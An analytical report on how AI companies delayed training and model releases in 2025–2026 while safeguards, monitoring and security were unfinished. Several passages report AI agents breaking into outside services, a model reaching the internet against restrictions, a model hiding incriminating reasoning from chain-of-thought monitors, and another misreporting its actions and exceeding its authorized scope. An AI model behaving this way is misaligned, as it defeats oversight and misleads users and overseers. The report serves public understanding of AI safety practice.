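Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus for potential shareholders mentions a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, with the stated aim of protecting the weights from theft. Tech Trenches dates the prospectus to October 26 and quotes it as saying that the company had "recently" made this choice. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later.

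That is probably right. If so, Anthropic decided on the delay before November and postponed a run that had not started, although NDTV reported in its headline that the company halted training. The stated reasons differ slightly. Reports of the filing mention only theft, while Amodei also cited alignment. Anthropic either gave investors the shorter explanation or found more work to do after October.

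The delay could also be longer than six weeks, since a run moved from the start of November to the end of January, thirteen weeks later, would still fit Amodei's description. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports his statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the delay. He called it proactive and said that Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary. The run will start if the company is satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. As the news reports describe it, this condition doesn't include a particular test result, so outsiders can't use it to predict when the run will begin.

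Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in this industry. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, he wrote, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it did in twelve a year earlier.

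Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks of progress, because it can keep improving existing models with RL and the work done during the delay might save time later. The next model will come out six weeks late only if pretraining was the binding constraint on its release and Anthropic can't make up the time in later stages.

### Finished models held back

The hold on general release affects models much closer to earning money. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This is the most direct statement in any of the four cases that an unfinished safeguard delayed a release, though Amodei didn't name the models or say how long the delays were.

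Yet Anthropic was still releasing models that autumn. Tech Trenches dates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to November 9, three weeks before the essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that the company had kept updating both lines. The pause may have started after November 9. Anthropic may instead have considered its classifiers good enough for these two updates but not for something more capable, which would fit Amodei's wording. In either case, "paused the general release" sounds broader than what customers experienced, since they had received new versions of the company's best models that same month.

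Delaying a model is expensive for Anthropic because its models earn most of their revenue while they are new. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, citing the prospectus, that more than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The company also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A delay of a few weeks would therefore use up a noticeable part of the period in which a model sells best, though it would cost less if customers kept paying for the previous version.

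Anthropic also delayed the internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei wrote that the company had limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Customers don't see such a delay, but it slows the development of the next model because Anthropic's researchers use its models in their work.

### Moving engineers to safety and security

Mathur reports that over the preceding months Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to the unfinished work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. By November 30 it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

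These teams build and run the models, so the transfers probably slowed other work. They also make it harder to tell what caused a delay in pretraining. If pretraining is on hold, some of its engineers have time for security. But if those engineers have already moved to security, the company may be unable to start pretraining on the original date. Anthropic could truthfully say in both situations that it was delaying the run to improve its safeguards, although only in the first did the unfinished safeguards alone set the date.

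The size of the move suggests that executives considered the safety work urgent, but it doesn't show how much sooner the work will be finished. An engineer who has spent years making training runs efficient knows useful things about the clusters that need protecting, but may need weeks to learn how to design a misuse classifier. Anthropic had about six weeks before January and was still moving people when it announced the delay.

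### Who could confirm the dates

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good reason to trust the pretraining delay more than the February date for Mythos, which Amodei gave eight months later in an argument on social media. The prospectus supports only the delay, its approximate length and the concern about theft. The move from November to January, the alignment work and the staff transfers rest on what Amodei wrote.

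Some outsiders might be able to check whether pretraining waits for safeguards. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. They might be able to look up when the company had planned to start pretraining and what was still unfinished, and could be there in January to see whether the run begins. They may not be free to publish what they find, though. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative in its earlier review.

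## When did OpenAI's training and releases wait for safeguards?

OpenAI has published more dates for its delays than Anthropic has, including the day it restarted its largest training run. In 2025 it prepared its biology safeguards early and, as far as outsiders know, didn't change any launch date because of them. In 2026 it paused training twice and released Astra weeks late because the protections around its models were unfinished. It also shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model itself did worse in tests.

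### Preparing for the High threshold in biology

In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology. OpenAI said a year later that it had responded by outlining plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. On July 17, 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

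Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, probably with a similar effect on the schedule. OpenAI had not publicly committed to an earlier date and did not describe the launch as late. The safeguards may have been ready early, or OpenAI may have waited a few days for them without saying so. The only release date it publicly changed that month was for an open-weight model, which it postponed for more safety tests, as the Greek news site Liberal.gr reported.

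### A model that staff had to stop using

One of the delays in 2026 affected only OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new evaluations and improve the model's behavior, and added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end before restoring limited access.

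Some of this work was on the model and some was on the protections around it, so it is hard to say which kept staff waiting. OpenAI could not have scheduled the new evaluations in advance, because it learned what they had to test for only by letting people use the model.

### The first training pause

The rest of the year's delays are easier to follow in order.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What it was waiting for |
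|---|---|---|
| Two weeks between July 20 and August 18 | RL training of its latest models meant for release | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| From August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Moving that work to stricter systems |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements for its training environment |
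| Until September 3 | Release of Astra | Stronger protections against misuse and unauthorized action |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and other work with its most capable models | A repair and further security testing |
| From September 28, with no end date | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Better behavior by the model |

Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents also broke into four other services in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not find out until about a week later.

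OpenAI began restricting its research systems on July 20. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the computing power used for reinforcement learning (RL) while teams adapted their work to the new environment. The company also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and used the time to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. Forlini described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its AI development for safety reasons.

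Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, mainly large RL runs and internal deployments. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The new requirement added work to the summer schedule, and training immediately had to wait for that work.

OpenAI could have done some of this work sooner. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". His company was the victim of the attack, but OpenAI's change of policy suggests that he was at least partly right. If OpenAI had extended its monitoring in the spring, the engineering would still have taken time, but more of it could have happened while training continued.

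OpenAI has given somewhat different accounts of the attack's role. On August 18, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. Two weeks later, a spokesperson said Astra was delayed because everything had been paused after the Hugging Face attack. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had already planned some of the security work and the attack forced it to stop training until that work was further along.

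In the first week of August, before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. His remark shows that the slowdown did not start with the finding about Astra.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day it paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all use of the model with tools, including use outside training and evaluation.

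This was less than the full halt that the Preparedness Framework calls for at the Critical level, because some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements and continued. OpenAI had not yet found that the model was Critical, only that it might be, so acting then was more cautious than waiting for proof. But within the same few weeks, OpenAI wrote the requirements, moved its work to meet them and judged whether it had succeeded.

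OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment (acting against its intended goals). That reading is doubtful, because OpenAI had given the model's hacking ability as the reason in its announcement, and on September 1 it called Astra its most aligned model to date.

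The same Axios article contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of August, Anthropic had disclosed its own RL pause.

### Where the computing power went

When OpenAI restricted Astra, it shifted most of the freed computing power to other models. In the RL work that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the week after August 7. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

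Those percentages imply that Astra's share fell from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by around 2 percent. Some researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for computing power they could no longer devote to Astra. The restriction therefore changed which models researchers worked on much more than how much research they did.

A safeguard that delays one model may slow a developer relatively little if its researchers can make progress on another. But the July restrictions applied to the environment in which OpenAI trained all its frontier models, so researchers could not avoid them by switching models, and RL computing fell sharply.

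More than half of the computing power for Astra's RL experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the safety and security improvements, so the later fall of 59.2 percent does not measure how much ordinary development stopped. OpenAI also chose which workloads to include in the figures, and an hour on another model may have been worth less to the company than an hour on Astra.

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run until August 28, by which time it had put the new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so delaying it probably had little direct effect on the model that came out six days after the hold ended, although both may have needed the same engineers.

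### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company did not say how many engineers it assigned or how many days of research it lost. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, but that estimate excludes the safeguards built afterwards.

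OpenAI's most specific figure for the burden is that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that runs the model. Forlini described this overhead as a burden on parts of training, but an RL run also uses computing power to update the model, so the total for a run should rise by less than 20 percent. OpenAI says the overhead varies considerably from one workload to another.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, after release, the company monitors all external tool use by Astra for signs of misaligned behavior, at "significant compute cost". A launch may therefore have to wait until there is enough hardware to run the monitor for every customer who uses tools, even if engineers finish building it on time.

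### The tests OpenAI cited for release

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1. The safeguard result it presented most prominently at the time came from its cyber jailbreak evaluations, in which requests try to get around a model's refusals and obtain help that OpenAI does not allow. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI ran the tests itself, on its own set of requests. Astra complied with far fewer of them than Sol did, 8.5 percent compared with 41 percent. But an attacker can try more than once, so 8.5 percent would be a high failure rate if refusals were the only protection. OpenAI also uses classifiers, looks for misuse afterwards, and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

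OpenAI did not give a pass mark for this test in its September 1 announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether a score of 85 percent would have delayed the release. They also can't tell whether Astra had already reached 91.5 percent in early August. The result supports the claim that the safeguards improved but does not show that the improvement determined the release date.

OpenAI also monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, for signs of misbehavior. This safeguard became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to.

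OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model less likely to misbehave. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI's framework permits a release on this basis, but the decision depended heavily on tests of the model's behavior, even though the summer's delay had been largely about the systems around the model.

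The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found Astra more likely than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated, unauthorized supply-chain attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that others will install. In OpenAI's own traps, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure. The two results are compatible because the situations were different, but they show that whether a model is judged ready can depend heavily on which situations the testers choose.

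### How late was Astra?

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. A small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, got its most advanced hacking functions first. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a program for defenders.

OpenAI has said only that Astra's release was some weeks late. OpenAI's training restrictions began on July 20, so they can't have delayed the release by more than 45 days. At most 27 of those days came after the August 7 finding. The delay was probably shorter, because it would have lasted 45 days only if OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra on July 20.

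Some outside evidence supports the claim that OpenAI postponed a release. On August 7, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official did not give the original release date, and Axios wrote that the timing had been unclear even before the announcement. Still, this means someone outside OpenAI knew about the plan nearly four weeks before the launch.

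The timing also suggests that safeguards were among the last things delaying Astra's release. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. A longer gap would have been more likely if OpenAI had still been short of computing capacity or finishing the product. However, a company can also wait until everything else is finished before announcing that its safeguards are ready.

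### The second training pause

On September 20, a research model gained limited access to the live internet during training, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. Mint reported that monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff took about five times as long as the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rules allow.

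OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), a news report on India.com, the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

The incident had contradicted an assumption in OpenAI's own safety case, a kind of document that the company was proposing that month to make compulsory for developers. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the summer's security work had not been enough. OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run only 23 days before the incident, having decided that its new requirements were in place. It may have believed they were adequate, but a developer can mistake an unfinished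 safeguard for a finished one until a model or a tester finds the gap.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on September 20. Kahn's headline, published on September 26, also placed the incident on the previous weekend, and September 20 was a Sunday. Some reports give the wrong date for the incident, including NDTV's syndicated story *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which puts it on September 2.

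Most of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI halted one training run on September 20, then decided on the wider pause and reported it on September 25. Work that continued until September 25 would have stopped for only about six days.

During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them before restarting. It also barred internet access for frontier-model training. The second pause may have been shorter than the summer's disruption because OpenAI had already moved much of its work to more secure systems.

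OpenAI's condition for restarting training was more specific than the one Anthropic later set for its postponed pretraining run. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had tested enough, and it did not announce the restart until October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year and had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

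OpenAI did not name any product that the second pause delayed. If its next release was waiting for something else, the 11 days may not have changed any launch date.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI said the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within what it was authorized to do. This decision was separate from the pause, and the September 20 incident involved a different model.

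Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used external tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

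GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before it had completed a difficult task. A model that keeps trying after its first attempt fails is more useful, but it may also keep trying when it should ask for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and how it reported its work to users.

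The unfinished item in the scheduling formula was the model itself, so finishing the security work sooner would not have prevented the delay. If OpenAI had kept to the October launch, the second pause might have delayed it, since the pause covered evaluations and tool use for the company's most capable models. But OpenAI ended the pause on October 1 and still did not release the model that month.

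More safeguard engineers might have helped a little. A monitor can stop some actions that go beyond what a user authorized, and OpenAI already ran one on GPT-6 Astra. But if a model often exceeds its limits, the monitor has to keep interrupting it, a poor result for a product meant to work with little supervision. Monitoring every action also does not make the model's reports to the user honest. OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model. It was uncertain how long that research would take, and OpenAI did not set a new release date.

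The standard the model failed is also unclear to outsiders. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, noted that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by scope and authorization. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

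### Who raised the concern about GPT-6.1 Astra?

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report published by Japan Today, attributes OpenAI's delay to concerns "voiced by its researchers". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI abandoned the launch after researchers flagged problematic behavior during testing. Mint identifies the researchers as the company's safety team. None of the three reports names them, and Jain is the only person quoted on the reasons for the decision.

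These reports make it fairly clear that staff found the problem and told others about it. The reports don't establish whether staff recommended shelving the model or only reported their results, or whether anyone argued for releasing it. OpenAI's rules gave the final decision to Altman or someone he had designated. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it.

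## What do companies do when a safeguard will not be finished in time?

A company with an unfinished safeguard can still keep its launch date by rewriting the requirement, testing for less time, publishing its evidence after the launch, skipping an approval, or releasing the model to fewer people. Critics have accused AI developers of most of these, and the developers have usually defended themselves.

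All five options weaken the position of the engineers whose work is late, because an unfinished classifier delays the launch only while the company still requires that classifier, tested to the original standard, for the original group of users.

### Changing the requirement

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply to the model. The ASL-3 standard already did not require protection against theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable government. According to Anthropic's change log, the new version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Employees counted as sophisticated if they had access to the systems that process the model's weights, which could include many researchers at an AI company. The change also matters for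 theft by outsiders, because a criminal group can break into such an employee's account and use the same access.

Anthropic called the revision minor, arguing that stolen weights add little to the main danger in question, an amateur getting a model's help with a weapon. Amateurs are unlikely to steal a model and run it themselves, but someone with other motives could steal the weights and publish them for amateurs to use.

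The company's plans from October 2024 addressed the risk from its own staff with clearance levels, temporary access to the weights, an insider-threat program and fake weights as bait for thieves. After the revision, it no longer had to show that such measures would stop a well-placed employee. Outsiders can't tell whether the measures would have met the old standard in May, so they can't tell whether the new footnote prevented a delay to the launch.

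The other dispute over Opus 4 concerned a promise in Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, Obsolete reported that the company appeared to have abandoned the promise. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safety measures. Anthropic later added that its current policy did specify which capabilities would require ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had also promised to define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4, before it trained an ASL-3 model.

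Both sides have a point. Anthropic had set thresholds for ASL-4 and ruled out that Opus 4 needed it, which was the part of the promise that mattered most for that launch. But it had dropped the more demanding part, and it explained this only in a linked document showing the edits, not in the main version history. Under the original promise, unfinished ASL-4 tests could in principle have delayed the training of an ASL-3 model, but after October 2024 they no longer delayed anything.

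Anthropic objected to the suggestion that it could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process makes a hasty change harder, but the people building the safeguards have no vote in it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

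The case for the new rule is that a developer that pauses alone may only let less careful rivals overtake it. The objection is that competition is the main reason a company would want to skip a pause, so the pledge now lapses when it would have mattered most. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), which proved premature because both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily paused some training by the end of August. The old pledge would still have helped an engineer with an unfinished safeguard, because it required a pause. Now the engineer has to persuade executives to choose one.

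OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

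Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. A reasonable argument for it is that if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's safeguard prevents less harm, and a long delay is harder to justify. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Another company's release could also make a safeguard optional even if the team building it is on schedule.

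OpenAI might not need the clause about rivals, because its framework doesn't specify how much assurance is sufficient. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. OpenAI could declare weaker safeguards sufficient without announcing any adjustment, whereas using the clause would require it to tell the public.

The same 2025 update removed persuasion from the risks covered by OpenAI's framework, so an unfinished persuasion test can no longer delay a release under the framework. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework now covers only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm is severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Fortune described the change as making tests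 for disinformation voluntary.

### Shortening the tests

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet the date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The testers finished in one week, despite complaints from staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the testing took nine days.

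A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had started dry runs a few weeks earlier. It had also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities so that they could begin as soon as the model arrived. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in the future.

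In April, the preparedness team had also agreed on a fallback with OpenAI's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests of GPT-4o showed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The fallback was sensible and gave the testers some influence over which version customers would get, but it also meant that a bad result would probably not have delayed the launch.

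When the testing estimate conflicted with the launch date, OpenAI kept the date and tested GPT-4o in a week. This doesn't show that OpenAI released a dangerous model, since the staff who complained expected it to pass. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that they sometimes had less than a week for newer models and quotes one current tester who called this reckless.

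The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how good the tests are, and OpenAI's defense relied partly on this. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to automated tests that made the work faster. Four days after the Financial Times report came out, OpenAI published its updated framework, which combined automated tests for frequent releases with slower expert reviews.

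Some tests are hard to speed up this way. To see how much a model could help with a biological weapon, testers may fine-tune it, or train it further on material chosen for the purpose. This requires special data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites the Financial Times's finding that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for this kind of test. In its safety report for o3-mini, a reasoning model, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for such tests and that it followed best practice.

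Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training has finished. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released. Testing checkpoints saves time by letting testers start earlier, but any later changes get less testing before release.

Less is known about testing time in 2026. Astra evidently got more than a few days of testing, since OpenAI released it four weeks after finding that it might be Critical, but the company was unusually worried about that model. The dates don't show how long testers had the final version, or how much time they get for an ordinary update.

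If a company doesn't decide in advance which tests it needs, executives can respond to a request for three more weeks by asking for whatever results the team can produce by Friday. The evaluations then appear to finish on time in the scheduling formula, but their results are a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

### Publishing the evidence after the launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. Obsolete noted that the card came weeks late and that the first version, in April, contained little detail.

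Google told TechCrunch that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. That is a fair reply, since a missing card does not prove that nobody ran the tests. But the public could already use the model, so calling it experimental would have done little to limit the harm if the tests had missed something.

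Anthropic has also published safety evidence after a launch. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for AI research at which its policy required a written case about misalignment. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had promised to write sabotage risk reports for such models regardless, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, after the model's system card. The timing didn't violate the policy, which didn't require a case for this model.

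When a company can publish a report after launch, a late report doesn't delay the release, and the people who write it lose some leverage. Engineers who have to explain their results to outsiders before a launch can say that the explanation isn't convincing yet, but if they write it three weeks after the launch, executives have already made the decision. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report is more useful in this respect, because the Safety Advisory Group reads it before the company decides.

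### Going around the approval

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability levels at which the board would review a model before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft says the board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, claimed that Microsoft had bypassed the board in 2022, according to a June 2024 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

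Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said that the India tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023. The denial was plausible because, according to Semafor, Microsoft had been testing chat features in India with earlier models since late 2020. But Microsoft later told the New York Times that the tests had included some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

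Shaw's mention of a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it set up the joint board's processes in 2021. Perhaps an informal group followed those processes before the board took its later name. If so, staff may have been unsure whose approval they needed, and the team running the test could have accidentally skipped getting it.

The bypass took away whatever leverage the reviewers had over the test. When they found out, they might have regained some by requiring Microsoft to stop until they had finished their review. If Kokotajlo is right that they let the rollout continue, Microsoft lost nothing by failing to ask. But his account of what the board did is secondhand, and reviewers who examined the model late might have found no reason to stop the rollout.

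Pausing work at OpenAI also would not have stopped the test, because another company was running it. OpenAI's safety staff would not have had this problem with ChatGPT.

### Releasing the model to fewer people

A restricted release is the hardest of the five options to judge, because restricting access can itself meet a requirement. OpenAI, for example, counts limits on access as a safeguard. In 2024 Anthropic described vetting the partners who would get looser safeguards as a "compensating control", a protection that makes up for a missing one.

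Whether it really makes up for it depends on what is missing.

| Unfinished work | What a release to a few vetted users does about it |
|---|---|
| Classifiers against misuse | Replaces much of their function, if the vetting is good and outsiders can't get into the accounts |
| Monitoring of the model's own actions | Leaves fewer sessions to watch, but the model can still go wrong in any of them |
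| Security for the weights | Very little, because a thief can still steal the same weights |
| Tests of the model's abilities | Limits the damage if the company has underestimated the model, but doesn't supply the missing results |

The restricted releases of Mythos and of Astra's most advanced hacking functions mostly address misuse. A restricted release would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test that involved no customers.

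A company can also withhold part of a model instead of limiting who uses it. OpenAI said it initially held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue safety work on them. Withholding features meets the requirement if the unfinished work concerns only those features. Holding back multimedia features would not make up for a shortened biology test, because a model can use text alone to explain how to grow a virus.

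A restricted release becomes a way to evade safeguards if the company keeps the label but drops the restriction, for example by calling a model a preview while letting anyone sign up. A program can also grow from 50 customers to 5,000 in small steps, none of which looks like a launch. At some point the company can no longer vet each customer properly, and then it needs the classifiers it postponed.

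A restricted release can increase or reduce the engineers' leverage. In the earlier invented example, delay cost $4 million a day, so executives would wait up to ten days to avoid an expected loss of $40 million. If a restricted release earns a quarter of what a general release would, each further day of waiting costs only $3 million, and the same executives would wait up to 13 days. Selling to a few customers first can therefore give engineers more time to finish the safeguards needed for a general release.

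But the engineers have less influence over the restricted release itself. If executives can always offer the model to a hundred companies first, an unfinished classifier no longer stops them from releasing it. The delay only limits how many people get the model, and only if the company keeps to the limit.

### When a rule deserves to change

Developers wrote many of these requirements before they had much experience with the models or the tests, so some were bound to be wrong. Anthropic found several such flaws in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its policy. The policy mentioned a safety buffer, meaning that tests should give enough warning to cover a model scaled up sixfold. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to do this. It explained that nobody on its staff could make such a prediction with confidence, so it had used rough estimates. If it had enforced the buffer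 literally, its engineers could have worked for months without satisfying it.

The same review found that Anthropic had finished a round of evaluations three days late. The company said the extra days had improved the tests, and it lengthened the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. It was right that a deadline can encourage rushed work, but the extension was much longer than the delay, and a model can improve a lot in three extra months.

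Anthropic also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It started tracking these gaps so that testers could avoid them, rather than concluding that the techniques were unnecessary. One would expect this from a company that relaxes rules selectively.

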